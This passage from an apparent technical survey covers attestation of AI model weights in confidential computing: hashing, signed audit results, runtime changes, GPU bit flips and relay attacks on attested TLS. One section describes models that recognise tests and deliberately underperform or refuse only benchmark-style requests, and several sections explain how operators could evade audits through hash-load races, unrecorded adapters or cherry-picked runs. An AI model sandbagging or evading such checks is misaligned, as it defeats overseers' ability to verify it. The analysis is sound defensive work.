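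An Intel quote for every answer would be slow for a busy service, and Duddu and He reduce the cost in two ways. The CVM can create a signing key at startup, get one quote that covers the public key, and sign all later answers with that key. Or it can combine many answers in a hash tree and request a single quote for the root. With four clients, A to D, each client's answer has a hash L, and the root is

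H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))

Client C receives L_C, L_D and H(L_A, L_B), and can recompute the root from them without seeing anyone else's answer. With 1,024 clients, each would need ten hashes besides its own leaf.

In tests where clients asked questions about a private document, generating a quote for each batch added 0.07–0.13% to the running time. Signing with a key inside the CVM added 0.003–0.005%. These figures exclude the hashing at startup and the overhead of running the model in a TEE.

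The system also shows why "the model" needs a careful definition. Its weight digest covers a base model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model less likely to reveal private data. A second model then checks each answer and rewrites it if it finds a leak. A client can't tell from the first model's digest alone which model wrote the final text, so the system signs separate statements for the check and the rewrite.

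*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies the same method to AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or a command line. It is meant to let regulators check what an agent did during testing without seeing the model's weights. For each model call, KNOX signs H(w, x, y), where w is the weights, x the input and y the output, together with the GPU's evidence. It hashes the weights once per run. An agent may use several models, and the separate statement for each call shows which one produced each step.

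KNOX records every step of the run in order. If m_i is the hash of step i and seq_i is its number, the record builds up as

c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i)

The final value changes if anyone removes, reorders or edits a step. KNOX also computes a hash of how the steps branch when several agents work in parallel. One Intel quote covers both values and the public key that verifies the signatures on the individual steps. The regulator checks the quote and the GPU's evidence, recomputes both values, and compares the weight hash for each call with the hash of the model the developer claimed to use.

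In tests with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, the quote and GPU evidence took about 4 milliseconds and each signature about 0.1 milliseconds. The total overhead, including building the record, stayed below 1%. As with the Trusted Model Environment, this figure excludes the initial hashing of the weights. The runs were long, from about 3 seconds to almost 4 minutes, so the same few milliseconds would be a larger share of a short chat reply.

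A weight digest doesn't show which weights were loaded if the server records what it intends to load instead of what it has loaded. KNOX has the same weakness. It works out which system calls an agent needs and sets up kernel filters to block the rest. Its signed record lists the permitted calls, but the Intel quote doesn't show that the filters were installed. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the installed filters to a runtime register.

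A signature on a reply shows which attested system produced it, but doesn't prove that the model computed it correctly. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested a similar scheme by putting the hash of an agent's result and a fresh nonce into a signed quote from a Trusted Platform Module. An attacker couldn't swap the result and keep a valid quote. But models usually generate text partly at random, so an outsider can't rerun the model and expect the same text. The client has to trust that the system's code returned the model's output.

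### From the evidence to "this reply came from h"

Whichever routes a service uses, the client has to accept six premises to conclude that a reply came from the weights with digest h:

1. The chip is genuine.
2. Its signing key has not leaked.
3. The measured image is the published one.
4. The code in that image hashes exactly the bytes that it loads.
5. Nothing changes those bytes afterwards.
6. The reply travels from that environment to the client.

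The conclusion fails if any of these premises is false, and the client can't check them all the same way. The chip maker's certificates support premise 1 only if premise 2 is true, and the evidence can't rule out a leaked key. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that attestation also depends on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

The client checks premise 3 by comparing the measurements with reference values. Premise 4 is about what the code does, so someone has to read the code. With dm-verity, most of the relevant code is in the standard Linux kernel, which many people have examined. If the server computes its own digest, the relevant code was written by the operator or its supplier. In both cases, whoever reads the code also has to check what happens to the weights between the disk and the GPU, because a server could read the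 right files and then round every weight to 8 bits before using it, and the digest would still be h.

Premise 5 covers anything that happens to the weights after measurement, such as an update that replaces them while the server is running. For premise 6 to hold, the evidence must include a key that belongs to the connection or signs the replies. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the attested software puts a fresh nonce and its connection key into the signed document. Without such a key in the evidence, an operator could show the client evidence from one machine and send replies from another.

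### How reproducible builds help

Published source code lets outsiders read what a program is supposed to do. But the CPU measures the finished image, and an operator could publish honest source code while running an image built from something else. A reproducible build closes this gap. It is a build process that always turns the same source code into exactly the same files, down to the last byte. A verifier can then:

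1. Download the published source code and build the image.
2. Calculate the measurement that the CPU should report for this image.
3. Compare it with the measurement in the signed evidence.

If the two match, the client knows that the machine started with the image built from that source, which supports premise 3 without relying on the operator's reference values. The match also supports premise 4, because anyone who reads the source to see how it hashes the weights is reading the code that the machine runs. Ordinary builds often don't match for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in a file or a slightly different compiler version.

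Few clients will rebuild an image themselves, so services also publish their measurements. Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* puts the hashes of the firmware, the CVM image and the weights in a public repository on GitHub. An automated process there builds each release and adds its measurements to a public log whose existing entries can't be changed. Researchers can search the log for releases that don't match the published code, and an operator would find it hard to give one client a special image without leaving a trace. A client who doesn't rebuild the image still has to trust GitHub's build process.

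If the source code is secret, the client can't do any of this and, as Imamura points out, learns only that something with a certain digest is running. One response is an attestable build, which Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. The developer builds the secret source inside a TEE, and the TEE signs a statement that links the source code's hash to the finished image's measurement. The build program must be open to inspection, but a malicious compiler inside it could still insert a backdoor.

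This establishes which source produced the image, but the client still can't read that source to check premise 4. Imamura proposes running automated checks on the source inside another TEE, which would sign the results. The prototype runs Bandit, which scans Python code for common security mistakes. A clean result from Bandit wouldn't show that a server hashes the weights it loads, so someone would have to write a check for that.

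## What does the hash tell an outsider when the weights are secret?

With open weights, anyone can download the files, compute h and compare it with the digest in a server's evidence, and run the model to see how it behaves. If the weights are secret, an outsider who receives h has nothing to compare it with. As Imamura notes, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble described the same difficulty for ordinary software in 2004. A digest identifies a program without showing its properties, which are what the person relying on it cares about.

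Even when the weights are secret, an outsider can compare digests. Two servers that report the same h have loaded the same files, and if a service's digest changes, the operator has changed the model. A client can also check h against the digests of open models to catch an operator selling an unmodified open model as its own, though the operator could avoid this by changing one byte. Publishing h poses little risk to the developer, because nobody can work out billions of weights from 256 bits. But a client can't tell from h how the model behaves, or even whether the file contains a working model, since a file of random numbers also has a valid digest.

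If the developer gave an auditor the weights, the auditor could compute h, test the model and publish both results. Developers rarely agree to this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. The auditor could instead test the model over the internet like a customer, but the operator could then read the test questions. The auditor also wouldn't know which weights produced the answers, so it couldn't link the results to h.

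### Signing a test result together with the digest

Property attestation lets an outsider learn something about a model without seeing it. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023), a prover, such as the company that trained the model, shows a verifier, such as a customer or regulator, that the model has a certain property. The paper covers properties of the training data, but the same approach works for test scores.

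*Laminator* (Duddu, Gunn and Asokan, 2024) runs the test inside an Intel SGX enclave. For a model M and a test set D of N questions x with correct answers y, the enclave computes the accuracy

a = (1/N) × (number of questions for which M(x) = y)

and signs it together with two digests:

σ = Sign(sk, H(M), H(D), a)

Without H(M), an operator could attach the score to a different model, and without H(D), it could hide that the test was easy. *Laminator* uses the same method for fairness, with a different scoring formula, and for robustness, with test inputs designed to fool the model.

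A client can now combine this certificate with the evidence from a running service:

1. The certificate shows that a known test program ran D on weights with digest h and got the score a.
2. The service's evidence shows that a known server loaded weights with digest h.
3. The digests match, so these are the same weights.
4. The service is therefore using weights that scored a on D.

The client has to check the test program's measurement as carefully as the server's, since a rigged test program could sign any score. The certificate describes a finished computation, so it doesn't need a nonce and any number of clients can reuse it. However, Imamura points out that if the chip maker revokes the test machine's firmware version, the certificate becomes invalid and someone has to rerun the test.

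The conclusion also covers only the weights. The same weights can behave differently with another system prompt, other sampling settings or another tokenizer, the component that turns text into numbers. An operator could pass a safety test with a system prompt that tells the model to refuse dangerous requests, then serve the same weights without that prompt. To prevent this, the certificate has to record these settings, and the client has to check that the service uses them.

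### What researchers have built

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that carries a test result all the way to a user's chat. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data. The model's provider and the auditor each encrypt their files so that only the TEE can open them, and neither sees the other's. The protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model M is too large for the test machine, a TEE makes a quantized copy M_q and signs the digests of both.
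2. **Audit.** A new TEE runs the test on M_q and signs the model's digest, the test's digest and the result R. It publishes this certificate in a public log.
3. **Use.** The serving TEE downloads the certificates, hashes the model that the provider loads and shuts down if the digest is wrong. It signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's digest and R.

The paper's audit pseudocode signs only the two digests and publishes the score, R, separately. Anyone could then pair the certificate with a different score, so an implementation should follow the main text and sign R as well.

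Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol with a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which can't use a GPU. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that is for its CPU server without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as 5 times.

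*PAL*M*, which uses Intel TDX and an H100, can attest to a test of a model. The quote covers hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the score. Whoever requested the test can pass the quote on to other verifiers, who get the expected hashes from an authority they trust.

Some datasets are too large for the CVM's memory, so *PAL*M* hashes each record as it reads it from disk. Training programs often read records in random order, which would give a different result each time with an ordinary running hash. *PAL*M* instead multiplies the hashes together:

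H(D) = g(d_1 ‖ 1) × g(d_2 ‖ 2) × … × g(d_N ‖ N) mod q

Here d_i is record number i, g is a hash function that outputs a number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so reading the records in any order gives the same result. But each record is hashed together with its number i, so the host can't swap two records without changing H(D).

This multiplication accounts for most of the extra time when a test reads its questions from disk. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the overhead as a share of the total time with attestation.

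| Task | Without attestation | With attestation | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test, held in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.46% |
| MMLU, read from disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.24% |
| German–English translation test, held in memory | 121.23 min | 121.71 min | 0.40% |
| Quantizing the model | 773.84 s | 812.92 s | 4.81% |
| Answering a single prompt | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 66.43% |
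| Answering 50 prompts | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.39% |

Two of these figures are slightly above the "<11%" that the paper's abstract gives for common operations. Attestation tripled the time for a single prompt, mainly because *PAL*M* spent 27 seconds on hashing. A server that hashes its weights once at startup would avoid most of this delay. The paper also checks the protocol with Tamarin, which searches a formal model of it for possible attacks. This analysis excludes physical attacks and assumes that the GPU and CVM have already set up a secure connection.

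Imamura's design assumes that the developer may be dishonest and present forged, outdated or mismatched certificates. One of its examples is a proprietary language model behind an open-source server. A test program in a CVM with a GPU runs a benchmark on the secret weights, such as one for resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the model's input), then signs the scores, the test settings and the weight digest. The client later looks for the same digest in the server's evidence, and it can rely on that evidence because the server's source code is public. Unlike a traditional certifier's signature, this certificate shows that the test program actually ran. Imamura didn't build this example, and the paper reports no running times.

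The closest thing to this kind of audit on a commercial model is a trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud and tested it with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Isaac, Messing and Lum expect the method to be especially useful for sensitive tests, such as those for cybersecurity.

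The trial still required considerable trust in Google. Its inference program contained proprietary code that AVERI, the non-profit organisation evaluating the model, couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders can't rebuild an exact copy of the operating system image because the build uses private signing keys. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report. AVERI's staff judged the outputs themselves, so the enclave had no final score to sign. The paper doesn't describe a digest that Gemini's customers could compare with the service they use. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, rather than the cost of computing.

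### When the operator chooses the test

An operator that wants a good certificate can choose an easy or irrelevant benchmark. A high MMLU score, for example, is little evidence of whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Attestation can show which test ran, but someone has to judge whether the test was a good one. If the test questions are secret, the client can't see what was hashed to produce H(D), just as it can't with h, and has to rely on the auditor or regulator who approved the test.

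The operator can also run a good test many times and publish only the best result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing because its answers vary from run to run. In 20 independent runs, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The same trick works with many versions of a model. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who reported that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published only the top scorer. Certificates wouldn't have prevented this, because the winning version did get its score. Imamura accepts this limit and writes that a verdict means only "this audit, under this configuration, produced these results".

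Clients can protect themselves against an easy test by deciding in advance which test and settings they will accept. Hidden failures are harder to deal with, but a public log would help if each run had to be logged before the test started, because outsiders could then see the runs that never produced a result. A log of finished audits isn't enough, since the host can shut the TEE down during a run that is going badly.

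### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, which could make a model with dangerous abilities look harmless. Another model might refuse dangerous requests written in the style of a benchmark but answer the same requests from ordinary users. Attestation can't detect this because the weights are the same in testing and in normal use, so the certificate and the service's evidence would both contain h and every signature would be valid. The auditor has to write tests that the model can't distinguish from normal use.

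Attestation is more helpful if the concern is that the operator trained the model on the test questions. The operator can publish h before the auditor writes the questions. Training the model on them later would change the weights and therefore h. Running the test in a TEE also keeps the questions secret, so the auditor can reuse them for the next model.

The inference program could also detect the test. It might look for known questions and return stored answers, or switch on an extra safety filter during the audit. The solution is to measure the program, have someone read its code, and then check that the service runs the same program. This wasn't fully possible in the Gemini trial.

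Schnabl and colleagues propose signing a model's replies. If an audited model later gives a harmful reply, the user could use the signature to show a regulator that the reply came from the model with digest h, which had passed the audit. The regulator would then know that the problem was with the audit and not with a substituted model.

### When one byte changes

If a developer changes one byte of the weights, the digest changes and the old certificate no longer applies. Saving the same weights in another file format can have the same effect. The model may behave exactly as before, but an outsider can't tell from the digest whether a change was harmless or harmful. This problem comes from attestation and can arise even if the audit was good.

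The developer can rerun the test, which is quick for some benchmarks. In *PAL*M*, MMLU took less than 15 minutes on each of the three models, which had about 4 to 8 billion parameters. A test that needs people to read the answers would take longer.

The alternative is to attest the change. In the preparation step of *Attestable Audits*, the TEE signs the digests of M and M_q together, so a verifier knows that M_q is a quantized copy of M. *PAL*M* can do this for both quantization and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), and a verifier can follow a chain of such certificates from an audited model to the one in use. These certificates show how the developer made the new model, but not that it behaves like the old one. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU and the full-precision model on a GPU scored 58.9%, although the two runs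 also used different context sizes. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour much more, so a client might accept an old audit certificate for a copy made with a known quantization program but require a new audit after any fine-tuning.

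## Can the model change after it has been measured?

Yes, the model in use can change without changing the measurements in the signed evidence, which were taken at particular moments, mostly during startup. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. On an inference server, the gap may last a few minutes, between two reads of a file, or several weeks, between restarts.

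The table follows one server with a 70-billion-parameter model through a day. The hashing time assumes the speed that Duddu and He measured.

| Time | Event | What the evidence records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | The host launches the CVM image | Launch measurement |
| 09:01 | Software in the CVM checks the GPU | GPU firmware and settings, in the GPU's own report |
| 09:02 | The server starts hashing the weights | Weight digest, at about 09:11 |
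| 09:11 | The server copies the weights to the GPU | Nothing |
| 09:15 | A client checks the evidence and starts sending prompts | The client's nonce |
| 14:00 | The operator loads an adapter or a new checkpoint | Nothing, unless the server records it |
| 02:00 | The operator restarts the machine | A new launch measurement and empty runtime registers |

NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as "typically a one-time startup event" that adds no delay to individual requests. But a client that still relies at 15:00 on its 09:15 check may have missed later changes. The operator may have added an adapter, an attacker may have taken over the inference server, or Intel, AMD or NVIDIA may have revoked a firmware version that was acceptable in the morning. After 02:00, the client's evidence describes a CVM that no longer exists. Swapping the GPU unnoticed is harder because, as *PAL*M* explains,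 the session keys from startup tie all later traffic to the GPU that the CVM checked.

### A race between hashing and loading

Suppose a server loads its model in three steps:

1. It reads the weight files from disk and computes their SHA-256 hash.
2. It puts the hash in the CPU's report data field.
3. It reads the files again and copies them to the GPU.

The operator controls the host, which provides the CVM's virtual disk. In step 1, the host returns the audited weights W, so the digest is h. In step 3, it returns W′, a fine-tuned copy with the same file names and sizes. The GPU now runs W′ while the CPU signs h. The client's checks still pass because the server is running its published code and every signature is valid.

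Linux can incidentally prevent this attack because it keeps recently read files in spare memory. The second read may then come from a copy inside the CVM, which the host can't change. But the CVM in *PAL*M*'s tests had 128 GB of memory, and a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, so Linux would have to discard parts of the files and read them from the disk again.

A program can also read the same data from disk twice without its programmer noticing. Memory mapping makes a file appear to be part of a program's memory, but the operating system fetches each piece from disk only when the program uses it. If a loader hashes a memory-mapped file and then copies it to the GPU, the operating system may fetch some pieces from disk both times.

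The race fails against a loader that copies each piece of the file into protected memory once and uses that copy for both the hash and the GPU. The host can't change the copy afterwards, so if it supplies W′ instead of W, the digest is H(W′), which doesn't match h. The weights reach the GPU before the hash is complete, so the server has to hold back its replies until then.

With dm-verity, a loader can safely read the files twice because the kernel checks each 4,096-byte block both times. If the host returns an altered block during step 3, the block doesn't match the hash tree and the read fails. To get past this check, the operator would need a different block with the same SHA-256 hash. The `check_at_most_once` option would bring back the race condition, because the kernel would check the blocks in step 1 but not in step 3.

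### Adapters, new checkpoints and conversions

An operator may have good reasons to load weights while the server is running, since many customers use adapters. An adapter changes a model's behaviour but leaves its original files untouched, so the digest of those files does not change. An operator could therefore show a client the digest of an audited model and attach an adapter that makes the model answer dangerous requests.

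The adapter needs its own digest. *PAL*M* hashes adapters separately when it attests a fine-tuning run, but its evidence for a single answer covers only the prompt, model, tokenizer, reply and the GPU's evidence. A service that adds adapters at inference would have to treat them as part of the model.

A hot reload, which replaces the whole model without restarting the server, causes a similar problem. If the server computed its digest at startup and signs that stored value with each reply, it will keep signing h after the reload. To avoid this, it can add the new digest to a runtime register before using the new weights. Let r_0 be the register's value at the start, and a the digest of a new adapter or checkpoint:

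r_1 = H(r_0 ‖ h)

r_2 = H(r_1 ‖ a)

If the operator later goes back to the original model, the register can't return to r_1. A client that requests evidence at any point before the next restart can see that the server loaded a. This works only if the measured code updates the register before every load. A simpler option is to build an image that can't load any weights after startup, though the operator then has to restart the machine for each update.

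Some servers also convert the weights as they load them, for instance by quantizing them or merging in an adapter, so the bytes on the GPU differ from the files even if the operator is honest. If the server hashed the converted weights, the client would get a digest that the auditor never published. It is more useful to hash the bytes as they arrive from disk and include the conversion settings in the measured configuration. The operator can also convert the model beforehand, have a TEE attest the conversion, and serve files that need no further changes.

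### Attackers inside the CVM

Hashing the right bytes doesn't help if someone can change the server afterwards. The CPU keeps the host out of the CVM's memory, but it doesn't protect the CVM from its own administrator. Someone with an administrator shell inside the CVM could start another program with a different model, or edit the running server's memory, without changing the launch measurement. If the administrator could also reach the signing key, the new program could sign replies that include h, the hash of the original model.

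The best remedy is an image that nobody can log in to, with no SSH server, no passwords, no working console and no management tool that can run commands. An auditor can confirm this from the image's source code, and the client can confirm from the measurements that the machine started with that image. The kernel's command line can also give someone access, because on an ordinary Linux system, adding `init=/bin/sh` starts an administrator's shell in place of the usual startup program.

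Without a login, the operator can't debug a live machine. If that is too inconvenient, the image could add an entry to a runtime register before it opens a shell. Later evidence would then show that someone had access, though not what they did.

An image without logins can still have a bug in the inference server, which handles input from untrusted users. An attacker who exploits the bug can run code inside the CVM and may be able to change the model or misuse the signing key. The measurements wouldn't change, because they were taken when the program loaded. Ordinary precautions, such as keeping the key in a separate process that the inference server can't read, reduce the damage.

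### Checking the model while it runs

Researchers have built systems that check a program or model during use, but not for confidential GPUs in data centres. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, designed one for device makers who want only their own models to run on their hardware. The model runs outside the TEE, because the usual TEE on Arm devices has only 10–32 MB of secure memory. Before selling the device, the maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer contains a watermark, a hidden pattern of bits. A protected program then checks the layers while the model generates text:

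1. A timer in the TEE requests a check after every 100 tokens.
2. The program chooses k of the model's L layers at random and copies them into protected memory.
3. It gives each layer a stored input and uses a secret matrix to extract the watermark from the output.
4. If any bit is wrong, the program blocks the model and resets the device.

An attacker who has changed t layers can escape if the random choices keep missing them. The probability of escaping r checks is

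P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and AttestLLM checks 4 at a time. If an attacker changes 4 layers, the chance of escaping one check is 61%, and the chance of escaping all ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation is about 0.7%. An attacker who changes only one layer would escape all ten checks 31% of the time, according to the same formula.

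In tests on six models, every watermarked layer passed and every layer without a watermark failed. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four layers of Llama-3-8B, those four failed and the other 28 passed. The checks increased the time per token by 8–9% on average. Running the whole model inside the TEE, one piece at a time, increased it by 473–626%.

AttestLLM relies on the device's operating system to report changes to the memory that holds the model, including added adapters. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an eight-core Arm processor, and it wouldn't work on an H100 server without major modifications. The measured operating system in a CVM could perhaps report these changes, but someone would have to extend the method to weights in GPU memory. Adding a watermark also changes the weights and therefore the digest, so the auditor would have to test the watermarked version.

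*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that take over a running program. Guo and colleagues had already shown that a GPU program can write past the end of a buffer and overwrite the address it should return to. The GPU then jumps to code the attacker chose. A hash taken at load time doesn't reveal this, because the code itself hasn't changed.

WarpGuard uses control-flow attestation, which records the path that a program takes through its code and compares it with a map of permitted paths. Recording the path of each of a GPU's thousands of simultaneous threads would produce too much data, so WarpGuard makes one record per warp, a group of 32 threads that normally execute the same instruction together on NVIDIA GPUs. Each time the CPU starts a GPU program, WarpGuard also records a hash of that program's instructions, the number of threads, and the place in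 the CPU program that started it. A verifier can then detect a legitimate GPU program that was started from the wrong place in the CPU program.

Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. When they reproduced the attack by Guo and colleagues, WarpGuard detected the jump into the wrong function. They argue that it would also detect altered or swapped GPU programs but didn't demonstrate this. In the prototype, a person has to inspect the launch records, and the verifier doesn't check the CPU's path.

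Across eight models for tasks such as image recognition, inference ran 15.5 to 120 times slower when WarpGuard recorded every block of code, and 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when it recorded only the start of each GPU function. Most of the delay came from the software tools that insert the recording code. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could trace programs in hardware.

Lindenmeier and colleagues write that the method is equally applicable to servers because its tools support separate GPUs, but they tested neither a server nor confidential mode. WarpGuard doesn't cover GPU programs compiled during use, which PyTorch can generate. Even if it worked on an H100, it wouldn't show the client which weights were in use, because it checks code and doesn't cover attacks that change only data on the GPU. A fine-tuned copy of the audited model would normally run the same GPU programs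 in the same order, so the records would look the same.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker may be able to change weights on the GPU without taking over the server. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show this on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. In its tests, an attacker who shared the GPU with a victim flipped bits in the victim's models, which reduced their accuracy by up to 80%.

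NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits for detecting and repairing errors. On the A6000, ECC can correct one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error in a different place. The GPU then flips a fourth bit to correct that apparent error and continues with the wrong data.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to access the target rows more intensively. With ECC off, they caused up to 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte on an RTX A5000. With ECC on, they tested four banks of an A6000's memory and caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect. The attack is therefore much more likely to crash the GPU than to change a weight silently. But the researchers also used such errors to take control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor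 breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four of the paper's cards when ECC is on. The paper demonstrates this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider for the other three didn't let the researchers turn ECC on.

So far, these results don't extend to H100-class chips. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the HBM GPUs they evaluated, and they leave attacks on HBM3, the H100's memory type, to future work. According to The Next Web, they also found none on GDDR7, which the RTX PRO 6000 uses. Future attacks may still succeed. The H100's ECC corrects one flipped bit and detects two, so three could get past it. HBM3 adds error correction inside the memory chips, but other researchers have flipped several bits at once in CPU memory with similar protection.

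Rowhammer is also less suited to attacking a confidential GPU, because the attacker has to run programs on the same GPU. In *PAL*M*'s setup, one CVM has exclusive use of the H100, so another customer can't run programs on it. An attacker who can already run code inside the CVM probably has easier ways to change the model.

Memory errors also happen by accident. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) describes a double-bit error on an H100 that crashed a user's job and took 19 hours to recover from. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Hopper GPUs correct single-bit errors and replace faulty rows of memory. An undetected error in the weights would leave the GPU with slightly different weights from those the server hashed.

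### What fresh evidence adds

A client can ask for new evidence at any time by sending another nonce. The CPU then signs the launch measurement again, together with the current values of the runtime registers. In *PAL*M*'s dataset tests, producing attestation evidence took 0.8–1.1 seconds, so a service could reasonably repeat this every few minutes.

| Change since the last check | Does fresh evidence show it? |
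| --- | --- |
| The machine is running a different image after a restart | Yes, in the launch measurement or boot registers |
| The server loaded an adapter and recorded it | Yes, in a runtime register |
| The chip maker revoked the firmware | Yes, if the verifier looks up its current status |
| The server loaded an adapter without recording it | No |
| An administrator or attacker changed the running server | No |
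| A bit flipped in GPU memory | No |

A single check at 23:00 would reveal the adapter that the server recorded at 14:00. Checking more often would reveal it sooner, but no check would reveal an adapter that the server didn't record. A restart empties the registers, so an operator could run another image between two checks and then start the approved one again. The client can notice the restart if the CVM creates a new key each time it starts and includes the public key in its evidence.

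Fresh evidence reports the recorded measurements again, but neither the CPU nor the GPU checks the weights in GPU memory to produce it. The server could copy the weights back from the GPU and rehash them, but the hashing alone would take as long as it did at startup. The client would also have to trust the same server software to report the result, and an attacker who controlled that software could make it return the expected hash, h.

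## How does a user know that the attested machine is the one answering?

Suppose an operator owns two machines. Machine A is a CVM with an H100 that runs the published server image and the weights with digest h. Machine B is an ordinary server with a smaller model. A client connects to the service and reaches B:

1. The client sends B a fresh nonce.
2. B forwards the nonce to A and asks for evidence.
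3. A returns genuine evidence with the client's nonce, the right measurements and h.
4. B passes the evidence on.
5. The client checks it, finds nothing wrong and sends its prompts to B.

*Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) defines a relay attack as one in which an attacker uses a valid device's evidence to make a compromised one appear valid. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the evidence is fresh even though it describes the wrong machine. Stopping the attack requires channel binding, which means that the evidence identifies the connection the client is using.

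### Putting a key in the evidence

The usual remedy is for software in the CVM to create a key pair and put a hash of the public key in the report data field. The client can then encrypt its prompt to that key, and B can't read it. (The encrypted message should also contain a key for the reply, or B could send back text of its own.)

The client can also use the key in TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The two sides derive their encryption keys from a Diffie-Hellman secret, much as the GPU and its driver do, and the server sends a certificate with its public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key. Attested TLS adds evidence to this process. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, does it:

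1. The client sends a random 64-byte nonce in its opening message.
2. Software in the CVM creates a new key pair for this connection.
3. It computes SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce). The result fills the report data field, and the CPU signs the report.
4. It puts the report inside the certificate and sends it to the client.
5. The client recomputes the hash from the certificate's public key and its own nonce, compares it with the signed report, and checks the measurements.

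If B sends A's certificate, it can't sign the handshake, because it doesn't have A's private key. If B sends a certificate with its own key, the hash doesn't match. B can still pass the encrypted traffic through to A, but then A is the machine that answers.

The idea of putting this information in the certificate goes back at least to *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which chose the certificate because this required no changes to TLS libraries. A server can reuse such a certificate for many connections, but then the report can't include a fresh nonce from each client. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the reports from Meta's system contained no timestamp or client nonce before launch. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and TLS keys and used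 them to run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta responded by adding the random number from the client's opening TLS message to every report.

### Diversion attacks

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors have found two weaknesses in attested TLS, diversion and relay. In diversion, the client reaches a different genuine machine from the one it intended. In ordinary TLS, a certificate authority issues a certificate vouching that a public key belongs to a domain name. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) point out that two attested TLS designs, including Intel's, send attestation evidence instead of this certificate. The client learns which software is running but not whose machine it is running on. Someone who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to another genuine machine running the same software,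 in the same data centre or, as Sardar (2025) notes, a different one.

If a connection is diverted to another machine that is intact, that machine still runs the approved server with the approved weights, so diversion alone doesn't break model identity or prompt privacy. It becomes dangerous when the attacker has already compromised that machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers diversion a threat only if the connection reaches a machine open to physical attack, and proposes proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation. This doesn't help a client who suspects the organisation itself.

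### Relay attacks and CVE-2026-33697

The relay weakness has a public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, modelled TLS 1.3 handshakes in ProVerif, a program that treats the cryptography as ideal and searches for ways to break a stated property. In their model, the server is the attester and only the server authenticates itself. They began with a version in which diversion was already fixed, to see whether relay attacks remained. The property they tested was

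if a client accepts evidence e on a connection with secret x, and a server produced e on a connection with secret y, then x = y

A relay attack violates this property because the attacker has one connection to the client and another to the real server, each with its own secret. Sardar and colleagues tested the property at three levels, where x and y stand for the Diffie-Hellman secret, the key that encrypts the handshake, or the key that encrypts the client's data. The third level is the strongest and implies the other two.

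They examined seven values that a server could put in the report data field. The table combines their July list with the one in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

| Value in the report data field | Where the researchers found it |
| --- | --- |
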